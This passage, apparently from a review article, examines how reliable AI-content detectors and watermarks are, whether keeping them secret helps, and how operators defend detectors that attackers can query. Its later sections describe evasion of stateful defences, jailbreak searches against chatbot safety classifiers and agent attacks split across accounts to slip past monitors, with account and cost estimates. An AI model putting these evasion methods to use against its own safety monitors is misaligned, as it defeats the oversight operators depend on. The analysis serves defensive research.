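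One remedy is to run all 23 detectors and flag a text if any of them does. This flagged 12% of human texts. The figure would have been about 21% (1 − 0.99²³ ≈ 0.21) if the detectors' false positives were independent, but they partly overlapped. A single detector trained on all 23 versions kept false positives near 1% but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Pangram almost never flagged a human abstract, but it missed from 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites to 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's.

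### Image detectors

In 2020, the computer scientists Nicholas Carlini and Hany Farid attacked one of the best detectors of AI-made images at the time. The detector was trained on images from only one generator, but it worked on images from many and normally had an AUC of 0.95. With full access to it, Carlini and Farid lowered its AUC to 0.0005 by changing pixels by no more than the smallest possible brightness step. The detector then rated nearly every fake as more genuine than nearly every real photograph. An attack without access to the detector still lowered the AUC to 0.22.

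Newer detectors have become much better at recognising unaltered images. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared 19 general-purpose AI models with people who had judged the same portraits. Between June and July 2026, models from two companies overtook every age group, and one of these models, Claude Fable 5, identified all the AI portraits correctly. The AI portraits came from the July 2025 versions of two generators, and nobody had altered them to fool a detector.

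Detectors' resistance to attack seems to have improved much less, since twenty detectors failed in tests by Hashmi and colleagues. Researchers who publish an image detector therefore risk helping forgers evade it, a conflict known as the deepfake detection dilemma.

### Who sees the scores in schools and publishing

Many universities check essays with Turnitin, which shows its AI report to instructors but not to students. Since 2024 it has also replaced scores between 1% and 19% with an asterisk because, it says, low scores are more likely to be false positives. Hiding the report keeps students from testing drafts against Turnitin, but they can easily get access to another detector. *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* (2024) lists Pangram at four free checks a day or 600 a month for $20, and GPTZero at 10,000 free words a month. A few hundred checks are plenty for a student with one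 essay, though too few for the long searches that Lowd and Meek ran against spam filters. Some companies, such as ZeroGPT, sell both a detector and a humanizer.

Admissions offices and teachers also have to decide what counts as a positive result. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on university application essays from before ChatGPT. Both rarely labelled an essay "AI". But also counting "mixed" verdicts and accepting lower confidence raised GPTZero's false positive rate about tenfold. The risk of a false positive was higher per applicant than per essay, because applicants submit several essays.

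In publishing, editors and conference chairs usually see the score before the author does. For its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, NeurIPS required submissions to be substantially human-written. The detector Pangram initially gave 28% of the 969 submissions an AI score of 100%. The chairs worried that Pangram's large text windows exaggerated the use of AI, so they reran it with windows of about 100 words, and the share of submissions scoring 100% fell to 2%.

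The chairs rejected 178 papers outright. Of these, 77 scored at least 90%, while others had lower scores and further evidence against them, such as a false declaration that the author had used no AI. Another 123 papers scored between 80% and 90%, and their authors could appeal by showing earlier drafts. Before deciding, the chairs had tested Pangram on passages from ten older papers. It flagged none of the passages that a model had only copyedited, which is hard to reconcile with the high rates Karr and colleagues found for light rewriting. Their instructions asked the model to make at least some changes to the prose, and ten passages are too few to explain the difference.

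The chairs published their thresholds, which makes the decisions easier to check but also lets next year's authors see what score to stay below. Another AI conference, ICLR, relies less on the scores and uses detectors only to pick out papers for people to examine, according to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*.

Limiting access to specialised detectors may soon matter less, because ordinary chatbots can now do the same job. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, found that Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram each caught 97% of fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 human-written texts, Gemini misclassified one as AI-written and Pangram none. Unlike Pangram, the chatbots also explain which features of a text led to the verdict. One of the researchers works at Pangram Labs.

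### Must detection fail as models improve?

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) argued that detection gets harder as models get better at imitating people. Their proof uses the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI writing. TV is the largest difference, across all sets of texts, between the probability that a human text falls in the set and the probability that an AI text does. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text.

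A detector's alarms pick out one such set of texts. The share of AI texts it flags can therefore exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV:

detection rate ≤ false positive rate + TV.

Adding up this limit over all possible false positive rates gives

AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and AI text is 0.2, no detector can have an AUC above 0.68, and one with a false positive rate of 1% can catch at most 21% of AI text. Better training cannot raise these limits, because the text doesn't contain the information a detector would need to exceed them. Sadasivan and colleagues estimated TV for a series of language models and found that it fell as the models became more advanced. They add that someone could also use a capable model to lower TV deliberately.

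In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues accept the bound but argue that it is too pessimistic in practice, because a detector often has more than one short sample. Their example is a social media account that may be a bot. One post may provide little evidence, but the total variation distance between collections of human and AI posts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of posts grows.

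Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of AI sentences and 40% of human ones, and nothing else distinguishes them. The total variation distance (TV) between AI and human sentences is then 0.2. With equal numbers of human and AI texts, a detector that sees one sentence from each text has an error rate of at least ½(1 − TV), or 40%. If the sentences are independent, a detector that counts how many of 25 sentences contain the phrase is wrong about 15% of the time. With 101 sentences, it is wrong about 2% of the time.

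Sentences in a real essay are not independent. If the same writing habit shapes all of them, the hundredth may add little evidence beyond the first ten. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) similarly cautions that a longer text may contain more evidence, but nothing guarantees that the error will shrink to zero. Length clearly helps in practice, though. Chicago Booth reports that GPTZero, Originality.ai and Pangram all lost accuracy on passages under 50 words. A platform can get more text by waiting for an account to post again, an option that a teacher judging an essay usually lacks.

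The prediction that human and AI writing would converge has not come true for plain AI text. Because the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text limits how well any detector can perform, a detector that catches 97% of AI texts and flags almost no human ones shows that TV is at least about 0.97 for that collection. Leading models also have recognisable styles. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 correctly identified the developer of 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

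These styles may come from the training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study which found that commercial detectors classify text from base models, which haven't had this training, as human. If the styles do come from this training, the current gap depends on how companies train their products and could close.

Text from newer models is harder to detect by some measures. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026), language models used as detectors averaged 80% accuracy on text by the older Llama 3.3 70B and 73% on text by Claude Opus 4.7. However, Nakajima and Mizuno found no significant relation between a model's release date and how often Pangram missed its rewrites. Newer models were also better detectors. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy at judging who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 94% for Claude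 Fable 5.2.

Humanizers come closer to the scenario in the impossibility argument because they are meant to reduce the difference between human and AI writing. But one detector's failure on humanized text doesn't prove that the difference is gone. RADAR's alarms were useless on the humanized federal passages, while Jev detected 57% of the same texts at a false positive rate of 5%, so by the bound, TV was still at least about 0.5. A better detector might find more, but one that wrongly flags 5% of human authors is of little use for deciding who cheated.

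## Does keeping a detector secret make it more reliable?

Secrecy can protect a detector from attackers for a while, but it also keeps honest users from adjusting to it and outsiders from finding its faults. Turnitin hides its AI reports from students, while NeurIPS published the thresholds it used to reject papers.

### The case for secrecy

Attackers improve by comparing the detector's results across attempts, so an operator who withholds those results makes the search take more time and resources. In *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) argue that every use of a detector makes it less likely to work in future, particularly against attackers who can do their own research. Even when a fake video is simply taken down, its maker learns that the detector caught it.

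Publishing a detector is also hard to undo, because an operator who has released the weights cannot recall the copies. A private detector can still be released later, so an operator who is unsure which policy is better has a reason to start with secrecy.

Keeping a detector secret can be valuable even if everyone expects the secret to come out. Leibowicz and colleagues note that fraud prevention has often relied on a period of obscurity. A detector that catches forged videos during the three weeks before an election has served much of its purpose, even if forgers learn to beat it the week after.

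Designers who follow Kerckhoffs's principle assume an enemy much stronger than real attackers. In *Learning Security Strategies*, Pavlovic describes this enemy as having ordinary computers but "omnipotent" programmers, who will find any practical attack that exists. Real attackers have only ordinary programmers. *Gaming Security by Obscurity* proposes to exploit this limit with "one-way programming", which would make a program's logic hard to work out, much as cryptography makes some calculations hard to reverse. The paper presents this as a goal that no one has yet achieved.

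### The case for openness

Secrecy also keeps outside researchers from testing a detector, so its flaws may remain until an attacker finds them. Outsiders also need access to check error rates, because a developer's own figures can be misleading. Leibowicz and colleagues give an example from Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, a 2020 contest. The entry that ranked first on videos Facebook had made for the contest classified about 83% of them correctly. On videos from the platform's users, it classified about 57% correctly, where guessing would give 50%, and it fell to 905th place. Keeping the entry secret would have protected it from attackers, but the users' videos weren't made to fool a detector, so secrecy would not have improved its accuracy on them.

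People who rely on a detector can also trust it too much. Ziv (2026) warns in an opinion piece, *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, that these tools may create false confidence in content marked as genuine. Published error rates would help readers judge how much confidence is justified.

People who face an accusation need a way to contest it, whether or not the law requires the detector to be opened. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code* that Claude's watermark could appear on human writing that Claude had edited, and that the detection tools had not been published. A student who had asked Claude to correct an essay therefore could not check it for the watermark before handing it in. Mike Masnick of Techdirt argued that the burden of watermarking would fall mostly on people who use AI properly.

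### Why Kerckhoffs's principle carries over only in part

Kerckhoffs's principle suits watermarks because a provider can replace a key almost instantly. Knowing the old key doesn't help an attacker guess a new one chosen at random from the about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible 128-bit keys.

Even after replacing a watermark key, the provider has to keep the old one to check older texts. Anyone who has stolen the old key can therefore still forge a text that appears to date from before the change.

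A safety classifier has no such key. The attacker wants to know where its decision boundary lies, and the operator cannot choose that boundary at random. If the operator of the five-word spam filter changed the weight of "winner" from 4 to −4, the filter would let more spam through. A useful filter has to give high weights to words that are more common in spam than in other mail, and the sender can guess many of those words.

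Retraining a classifier on similar data tends to produce a similar boundary, so some of the old attacks will still work. Kerckhoffs's remedy for a leak, changing the key, therefore doesn't carry over to classifiers. His warning about leaks still applies, and because a surrogate can reveal part of the secret, the operator has to plan for attackers learning roughly how the model behaves even if nobody steals it.

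### When does disclosure help the defender?

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, began with two slogans that cannot both be right everywhere. Computer-security experts say that there is no security through obscurity, while a famous slogan of the Second World War was "loose lips sink ships". Swire asked how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders, for example by teaching them to fix a weakness. The answers give four cases:

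| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

Swire argued that secrecy works best against a first attack, and much less well when attackers can probe a defence easily and repeatedly, as they can with firewalls and mass-market software. In *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), the security writer Adam Shostack drew attention to Swire's variable L, the amount an attacker learns from each attack. Swire rated such factors only as high or low, and agreed in a reply on Shostack's blog that L is often hard to estimate.

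Suppose a filter on a public website misses one altered fake in 1,000, and the misses are independent. Anyone can query the filter by uploading a file, and an attacker who tries 1,000 variants has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Hiding the filter's design does little to stop this. Publishing the design could help many other websites that run similar filters, as well as users who want to understand why the filter blocked them.

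The other detector belongs to a small forensic team that examines a few important videos a year. A forger who has never seen it gets one attempt, with a 0.1% chance of success. If the team published the detector, the forger could test 1,000 variants privately and release only one that passed, which would raise the chance of success to 63%. Few other people would benefit from publication, and the team can repair the detector without telling anyone else, so this is close to Swire's military case.

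The website's filter is harder to categorize. If attackers learn a lot from each verdict, they will soon know most of what publication would reveal, and the filter belongs in the open-source case. But in the watermark tests by Milis and colleagues, verdicts helped attackers only a little, while token scores helped them a great deal. A detector like that belongs under information sharing, because publishing everything would help both attackers and defenders. Secrecy can still be useful when attackers query a detector often, depending largely on how much each answer reveals.

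The security researcher Dave Aitel objected to Swire's distinction, arguing that an attacker needs only one copy of a program and can run it as often as necessary (quoted in Aitel, 2004, *Security & Obscurity*). Swire replied that this does not hold when the program runs on someone else's system. Both points apply to detectors, because a forger with a leaked copy of the forensic team's model is no longer limited to one attempt. Aitel also pointed out that people notice when someone steals a chair but may not notice a hack, so the team might keep trusting a detector that attackers already have.

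Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Swire's follow-up, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, treats the wish to stay ahead of competitors as a separate motive. If a vendor says it cannot reveal its error rates "for security reasons", a customer cannot easily tell whether the motive is security or competition.

### How hiding a rule can make it less accurate

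Swire's model divides people into attackers and defenders, but many of the people a detector judges are neither. An honest writer may rephrase a passage to avoid a false accusation, and a legitimate company may change its newsletter to get past a spam filter.

Researchers in strategic classification study what happens when people adapt to a classifier that judges them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that admits children partly by the number of books their parents own, because children from homes with many books tend to do well. Parents who learn of the rule can buy many books that nobody reads.

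In the basic model, the decision-maker publishes a classifier f, and each person may change their features from x to y at a cost c(x, y). Acceptance is worth 1 to the person and rejection −1, so someone who would be rejected changes their features only if they can gain acceptance at a cost below 2. The decision-maker anticipates these changes and chooses the f that classifies people most accurately after they have made them. Hardt and colleagues warned that "secrecy is not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can learn from past decisions.

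For example, an email service might assign each bulk sender a trust score and block those below a threshold. Senders whose natural score is at least 50 are legitimate, and the rest are spammers. Any sender can raise its score by up to 20 points, but a larger increase is too expensive. If the service published a threshold of 50, spammers with natural scores from 30 to 49 would get through. It therefore sets the threshold at 70, which legitimate senders can reach but spammers cannot.

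Now suppose that the service hides the threshold and the senders guess that it is 65. The table shows what happens to ten senders.

| Natural scores | Type of sender | Threshold of 70 is public | Threshold is hidden, senders guess 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 30, 40 | Spammers | Stay put, blocked | Stay put, blocked |
| 45 | Spammer | Stays put, blocked | Moves to 65, blocked |
| 50, 55, 60 | Legitimate | Move to 70, accepted | Move to 65, blocked |
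| 65 | Legitimate | Moves to 70, accepted | Stays put, blocked |
| 75, 85 | Legitimate | Stay put, accepted | Stay put, accepted |

The service makes no errors with the public threshold and four with the hidden one. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the difference between the two error rates the price of opacity:

price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f),

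where f is the real rule and f̂ is the rule people think they face. Here the price is 40 percentage points. If the senders had guessed 75 instead, only the one with a score of 50 would have given up, and the price would have been 10 points.

A small misjudgment can do this much damage because people make the smallest change they think will work. The senders gather just below the real threshold, so a guess that is five points too low affects everyone who relied on it. The service could cut its errors from four to one by lowering its threshold to 65, but it does not know what the senders have guessed, and secrecy has made their behaviour harder to predict.

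Ghalme and colleagues proved that hiding the rule must reduce accuracy if the share of people whose outcome changes is more than twice the public rule's error rate. The changes can't correct more mistakes than the public rule made, so above this threshold they must add more mistakes than they correct. In the email example, secrecy changes the outcome for 40% of senders and the public rule makes no mistakes, so the condition holds.

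Another test used 20,222 loan requests from the lending website Prosper. Simulated applicants guessed the approval rule from other people's results and changed their applications accordingly. Hiding the rule lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few results, and by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. When applicants had few results to learn from, about half of the creditworthy ones who would have passed under a public rule failed under the hidden one.

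Applicants with few useful contacts did worse. In one simulated case, an applicant would have qualified without changing anything, but most of her contacts had failed to get loans, so she misjudged the rule, altered her application and was rejected. The exact losses may not carry over to real lenders or detectors, because the experiment used Prosper's own risk grades as the correct answers and modelled every applicant as adapting in the same calculating way.

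Frequently changing the hidden rule can make matters worse. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies people who respond to a weighted average of past rules, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one that followed it. In some worst cases, hiding the current rule multiplies the decision-maker's mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), or ten when γ is 0.9.

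### Why the result does not protect malicious users

Ghalme and colleagues showed that hiding a rule without changing it can only turn acceptances into rejections. This lowers accuracy if the people newly rejected deserved acceptance, and raises it if they did not.

If the four senders with scores from 50 to 65 were spammers instead, the public threshold would let them all through and the hidden one would block them. The price of opacity would then be −40 percentage points, so hiding the threshold would be the better policy. Ghalme and colleagues also found a negative price of opacity in one of their simulations.

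Hiding a rule can never remove more errors than the public rule makes. An attacker with full knowledge may beat a public safety classifier nearly every time, so secrecy could have plenty of room to reduce errors. The condition that guarantees a positive price of opacity requires a group larger than twice the public rule's error rate, which is impossible when that rate is above 50%.

Most detectors judge both honest and malicious people. The price of opacity is a much stronger argument against hiding a rule when many honest people have to adapt to it, as writers of essays and newsletters do, than when nearly everyone who adapts is trying to do harm.

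Hiding a fixed classifier also helps only until people work out what it does. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, simulated people who shared the decisions they received, with 5% of the reports wrong. On a credit-card fraud dataset, a hidden classifier at first did at least as well as the best public alternative in the study. It lost this advantage within 100 shared reports.

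Their public alternative picks one of two known classifiers at random for each decision. Someone who can satisfy either classifier but not both can't be sure of succeeding, so adapting may not be worth the effort. Across three datasets, the largest accuracy gains over the best single public classifier ranged from 8 to 15 percentage points. But this method can treat two identical applications differently. In the model, each person also gets only one decision, whereas an attacker who can resubmit the same content will soon get the easier classifier.

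### Partial disclosure

*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) shows that revealing part of a decision rule can improve accuracy when the information helps qualified people pass but is not enough for unqualified people to pass.

In the email example, the service could announce only that its threshold lies between 70 and 75. Cautious senders would aim for 75. The service would then wrongly block one legitimate sender, compared with four when everyone guessed 65. A fully public threshold would still do better.

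Being vague about a rule can also work better than disclosing it fully. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) describe an employer who could test either of two topics. A candidate who knows only one can't be sure of passing, and may decide that learning the other just for the interview takes too much effort. Geary and Gouk found that this advantage also disappears once people can tell which of the possible rules is in use, though when gaming the rule takes little effort, they may have to probe deliberately to find out.

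### The deepfake detection dilemma

Leibowicz and colleagues argue that a detector of AI-made video, images or audio becomes easier to evade as more people gain access to it, which they call the "detection dilemma". To look for a workable compromise, they consulted ten people from newsrooms, technology companies, research and human-rights work in three one-hour workshops.

They distinguish five levels of exposure:

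| What the developer shares | What outsiders can do | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | Run and study their own copy | Any determined forger can hide the traces it looks for |
| Open queries | Test almost as many files as they like | Determined forgers eventually find a way past |
| The design without the trained weights | Train their own version | Evasion takes much more data, skill and computing |
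| Queries for vetted users | Test files until the developer withdraws access | Trusted groups can share results at little cost |
| Nothing | Nothing directly | Forgers cannot probe it, but it still misses unfamiliar kinds of fake |

Leibowicz and colleagues recommend "goldilocks exposure", in which developers share neither too much nor too little. If they share too little, fewer people will study detection and most defenders will not get the latest tools. But each developer might prefer more secrecy, or more openness, than is best for society.

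They propose several tiers of access. A small group of trusted organisations would share the strongest detectors and use them sparingly. Weaker versions would be offered as a monitored service with limited queries. Civil-society organisations would vet journalists and fact-checkers for this service, and could lose their own access if they vetted carelessly. A video that could cause serious harm would move up to stronger detectors. Newsrooms without experts could send material to specialised forensic services, and users would receive training as well as software.

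This arrangement would give forgers few chances to learn from the strongest detectors, much as in the earlier example of the forensic team. It also lets the developer respond to a leak. In one scenario the group imagines, a government agent steals a reporter's password and uses it to check a fake. The developer notices the unusual traffic and locks the account, but couldn't cut off access this way if the agent had downloaded the model.

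Operators can also reveal less through their responses. Immediately removing or labelling a video gives its maker a stronger signal than acting later against the account without naming the video that led to the decision. But withholding the reason makes it harder for an innocent user to appeal, and Leibowicz and colleagues acknowledge that it may reduce public trust in the decision.

The proposals come from expert discussions rather than a test of tiered access, and the group did not claim to have found a single best approach. It warned that access restrictions could leave journalists in poorer countries without useful tools unless someone paid for vetting and forensic help there. Private detectors would still need regular testing on new kinds of fakes, because secrecy does not help them detect content they were not trained to recognise.

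### Watermark removers that nobody could check

Anthropic began watermarking Claude's text worldwide on 2 August 2026. Within days, developers were offering tools to remove the mark. By 13 August, one project on the code-sharing site GitHub had more than 4,500 stars, which users give to projects that interest them. By 19 August it had more than 14,000 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools*).

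Many sellers and developers said their tools worked, but SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) noted that nobody could verify this because Anthropic had not released its detector. Many of the tools only removed metadata or hidden characters, which are separate from the pattern in Claude's choice of words. Guillaume Meyer, who made the popular GitHub project, admitted at first that its rewriting function did not yet work. Stanciuc described a tool that did rewrite the text, but could not guarantee the watermark was gone.

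Montti (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals What The Watermark Is And How It Can Be Defeated*, reported that Anthropic had explained how the watermark worked and what its limits were. Publishing the method without the key follows Kerckhoffs's advice, but Anthropic also withheld the verdicts that users needed to test the tools.

This made it harder for sellers to improve their products and for buyers to choose between them. The products may still have worked, because rephrasing without a detector removed most single-key watermarks in tests by Milis and colleagues. A developer could therefore have a working tool without being able to prove it. Outsiders also could not check how well Anthropic's watermark survived the tools, and the number of stars shows only that people were interested.

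Chinese platforms, by contrast, show users when they have identified an image as AI-made. *几块钱抹掉AI生成图水印绕过平台！去AI标识工具藏风险* (尹, June 2026) describes a test by reporters from the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily. The platforms they tried labelled their AI-made pictures of jewellery within ten minutes. The reporters then ran the same pictures through label removers, most of which cost between 1 and 10 yuan on second-hand marketplaces. When they uploaded the processed pictures, no labels appeared.

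Because the labels were visible, sellers and buyers could confirm that the tools worked, but the newspaper could also discover how weak the platforms' checks were. Experts told the reporters that platforms relied mainly on information stored with each file, because examining the pixels of every upload would be slow and expensive. One said a true hidden watermark in the pixels would have survived. The platforms could therefore have caught more of the altered images by using stronger checks, whether or not they kept those checks secret.

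## What protects a detector that attackers can query?

A chatbot or a photo-sharing site has to accept content from strangers, so its operator cannot stop attackers from querying the detector. The operator can reveal less in each answer, make queries more expensive, or look for signs of an adversarial search.

### Verdicts, query limits and identity checks

The simplest protection is to return a verdict without the score. In the watermark tests by Milis and colleagues, this removed most of the advantage a forger gets from a public detector. It did not stop the UK AI Security Institute's automated search against chatbot classifiers, which worked from verdicts alone. Withholding the score slightly inconveniences honest users, because someone whose message is blocked cannot tell whether it was a borderline case.

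An operator can hide the verdict too, for instance by quietly giving a suspicious request a weaker answer. Honest users who are flagged by mistake then get worse service without knowing why. In June 2026, after a backlash, Anthropic said it would tell users when it rejected or downgraded their requests over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, 2026).

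Query limits have to be much tighter than usual to slow a search. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, noted that Google's image-recognition service allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute and charged $1.50 per 1,000. At those rates, one attack they tested, which took about 14,700 queries, would take eight minutes and cost $22. A limit of 100 queries a day per user would stretch the attack to almost five months, but an attacker with 147 accounts could still finish in a day, and the limit would shut out a business that checks thousands of pictures.

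How well query limits work therefore depends on how hard it is to open extra accounts. Operators can ask for a phone number, a payment card or an identity document. This makes extra accounts more expensive, but honest users lose some privacy, and people who don't have the required item are excluded.

### Closing accounts

Many services slow down or suspend accounts that trigger too many flags. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) therefore argues that researchers should count an attack's flagged queries as well as its total queries. Existing verdict-only attacks triggered so many flags that they would probably have failed against a real security system. New attacks designed to avoid flags reduced the number by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, though some needed far more queries in total.

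Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). This figure includes accounts banned for reasons other than attacks, such as signing up from a country Anthropic does not serve.

Wrongful bans are hard to count. For the second half of 2024, Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 bans overturned. About 4% of appeals succeeded, but there was only one appeal for every 30 bans, and nobody knows how many of the unappealed bans were wrongful.

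### A defender's cost estimate

An operator can estimate what account closure costs an attacker. The figures in this example are invented, except for the 7.3-fold reduction from Debenedetti and colleagues. Suppose a search triggers 100,000 flags and the operator closes each account at its 20th flag. The attacker then needs

100,000 / 20 = 5,000 accounts.

If an account costs $1 to open, 5,000 accounts cost $5,000. If an identity check raised the price to $20, the total would be $100,000.

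The service also has a million honest users, who each send 200 queries a month. The detector wrongly flags 0.5% of these queries, so the average honest user gets one false flag a month. The table shows how the estimate changes with the circumstances.

| Situation | Accounts the attacker needs | Honest accounts closed per month |
|---|---|---|
| Each account has its own count | 5,000 | Practically none |
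| The attack triggers 7.3 times fewer flags | 685 | Practically none |
| Linked accounts share a count, in groups of ten | 50,000 | About 3,400 |
| Separate counts, but the detector often flags 10,000 honest specialists | 5,000 | More than 5,000 |

Counting flags across linked accounts helps if the operator can tell which accounts belong together, for example from a shared payment card or network address. If an attacker's accounts are linked in groups of ten, the 20th flag in a group closes all ten, so the attacker needs ten times as many accounts. But honest people share networks too. If the operator also links them in groups of ten, each group gets ten false flags a month on average, and about one group in 300 reaches 20 by chance.

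That calculation assumes that false flags fall on users at random. In practice they fall mostly on people whose work resembles misuse, such as security professionals. If the detector flags 10% of the queries from 10,000 such users, each user averages 20 flags a month, and more than half of them lose their accounts even without any sharing.

The estimate of 5,000 also assumes that the attacker uses each account until losing it. With 5,264 accounts, the attacker could stop at 19 flags on each and lose none. If the operator cleared the flag counts every month, an attacker with 500 accounts could finish in 11 months.

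### Delayed and offline review

If an operator closes an account as soon as it detects a search, the attacker learns which query triggered the detection. Chen and colleagues suggest delaying the closure, either by a random number of queries or until a fixed point. They estimate that an attacker who probes as efficiently as possible learns about 5.6 bits from each closed account, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

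Suppose the operator closes an account only when its query count reaches a power of two, and no user sends more than about a million queries. There are only 21 possible closing points, so each closure reveals at most log₂ 21, or 4.4 bits. But an account that triggers the detector just after its 1,024th query stays open until its 2,048th, so the attacker may need only half as many accounts.

Delay also gives the operator time for checks that are too slow or expensive to run on every message, such as human review. These checks can lead to a ban or a better detector, but they happen after the user has already received the answer. An honest user may lose their account days later without learning which message caused the ban.

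### Random variation

An attacker with a copy of a fixed detector can test inputs privately and submit only those that pass. *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* (2024) proposes picking a detector at random from a large family for each input, so that the attacker can no longer be sure from a private test whether an input will pass.

Picking a detector at random from a family for each submission works much better against an attacker who gets one attempt than against one who can retry. An altered picture that gets past a fifth of the detectors has a 20% chance of passing on a single attempt, and an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten.

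Attackers can also expose random noise in a detector's answers by repeating a query. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) warns that an attacker who knows about such a defence can repeat the query until the answer changes. *ADS-C* (2026), a defence against classifier copying, avoids this by calculating the variation from the input, as the watermark detector by Pang and colleagues does.

The drawback is that an honest user who gets a wrong answer because of the variation will get it again on every attempt. *ADS-C* argues that this is still better than inconsistent answers, and that the errors mostly affect inputs on which the classifier already had low confidence.

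### Recognising a search from its queries

An ordinary detector is stateless, meaning that it evaluates each query on its own. A stateful detector stores earlier queries, as some watermark detectors did, and checks for runs of similar inputs, which honest users of an image classifier rarely send.

In the 2019 design by Chen and colleagues, a neural network E turns each picture into a list of 256 numbers, with similar lists for pictures that look alike. For each new picture x, the software finds the k most similar pictures x_i from the same account and calculates the average distance:

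d(x) = (1/k) Σ |E(x) − E(x_i)|.

It flags the query if d(x) is below a threshold. Chen and colleagues set k to 50 and chose a threshold that would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures.

Chen and colleagues first ran two standard attacks that had not been adapted to the defence. Both eventually succeeded, but one triggered an average of 288 flags and the other 6,377. The rate was one flag for every 51 queries, which is close to the maximum because the defence clears its history after each flag and then needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. If each flag closes an account, an attacker needs hundreds or thousands of accounts to alter one picture. The most effective adaptive attack they found succeeded 76% of the time and still triggered 97 flags.

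An attacker could avoid flags by waiting for old queries to drop out of the history. If the service stored the last 10,000 queries, the attack would take about 970,000 queries and cost about $1,500, compared with $20 without the defence. If the service stored queries for 100 hours, the attack would take more than a year. Storage would cost the service at most 14 cents per user per month.

The harm to honest users could be much greater. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, someone who checks 1,000 pictures should expect one false flag, and here a single flag closes the account. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate.

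To counter attackers with many accounts, *Blacklight* (2020) compared queries from all users and refused those too similar to earlier ones, instead of closing accounts. It computes short codes called fingerprints from parts of each picture and checks how many match an earlier query's. It often detected attacks after a handful of queries, when they needed thousands to succeed. In simulations where attackers learned far more from each query than real ones could, it detected 100% of one attack and 81% of another.

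Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, then tested four stateful defences, including Blacklight and the design by Chen and colleagues. Their attacker saw only the system's responses and did not know which defence it used, if any. Against each defence, at least one attack succeeded 99% of the time or more. The extra queries cost at most about $18 per picture. Beating the design by Chen and colleagues took fewer than 25 accounts, and one newer, more efficient attack needed only two.

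These defences failed because a refusal reveals that a query was too similar to an earlier one, so the stateful defence becomes a second detector that the attacker can search. Making Blacklight stricter raised its false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Feng and colleagues also considered returning random answers instead of refusals, but a random answer may be the wrong answer that the attacker wants.

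*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes part of the weakness to comparing queries one pair at a time. Honest queries that happen to be similar can cause false alarms, and an attacker can evade detection just by keeping each query far enough from the others.

### Looking for patterns across chatbot accounts

Stateful detection is harder for chatbots because people can reword a request freely and many honest users ask similar questions (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026, *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*). A chatbot's detector therefore has to judge whether a group of similar requests is harmful, not just find the group.

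*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for catching attackers who split a hacking task across several accounts so that each conversation looks innocent. An ordinary monitor scores each request, and the software groups the request with similar ones from other accounts. Once a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads them together and decides whether to refuse the latest one. About 99% of traffic skips this second step and is barely delayed.

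With 100 honest conversations for every malicious one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of attacks while refusing something in 1.47% of honest conversations. The best ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same false positive rate. With ten honest conversations for every malicious one, the new monitor caught more than 80%, though with more false positives. A real service has far more honest traffic than either test, and Brown and colleagues found that the new monitor's advantage shrinks as this traffic grows.

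The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which it was not designed to detect. Six testers with full access to it spent two months attacking successive versions. They tended to reuse variants of the same attack, even after switching accounts.

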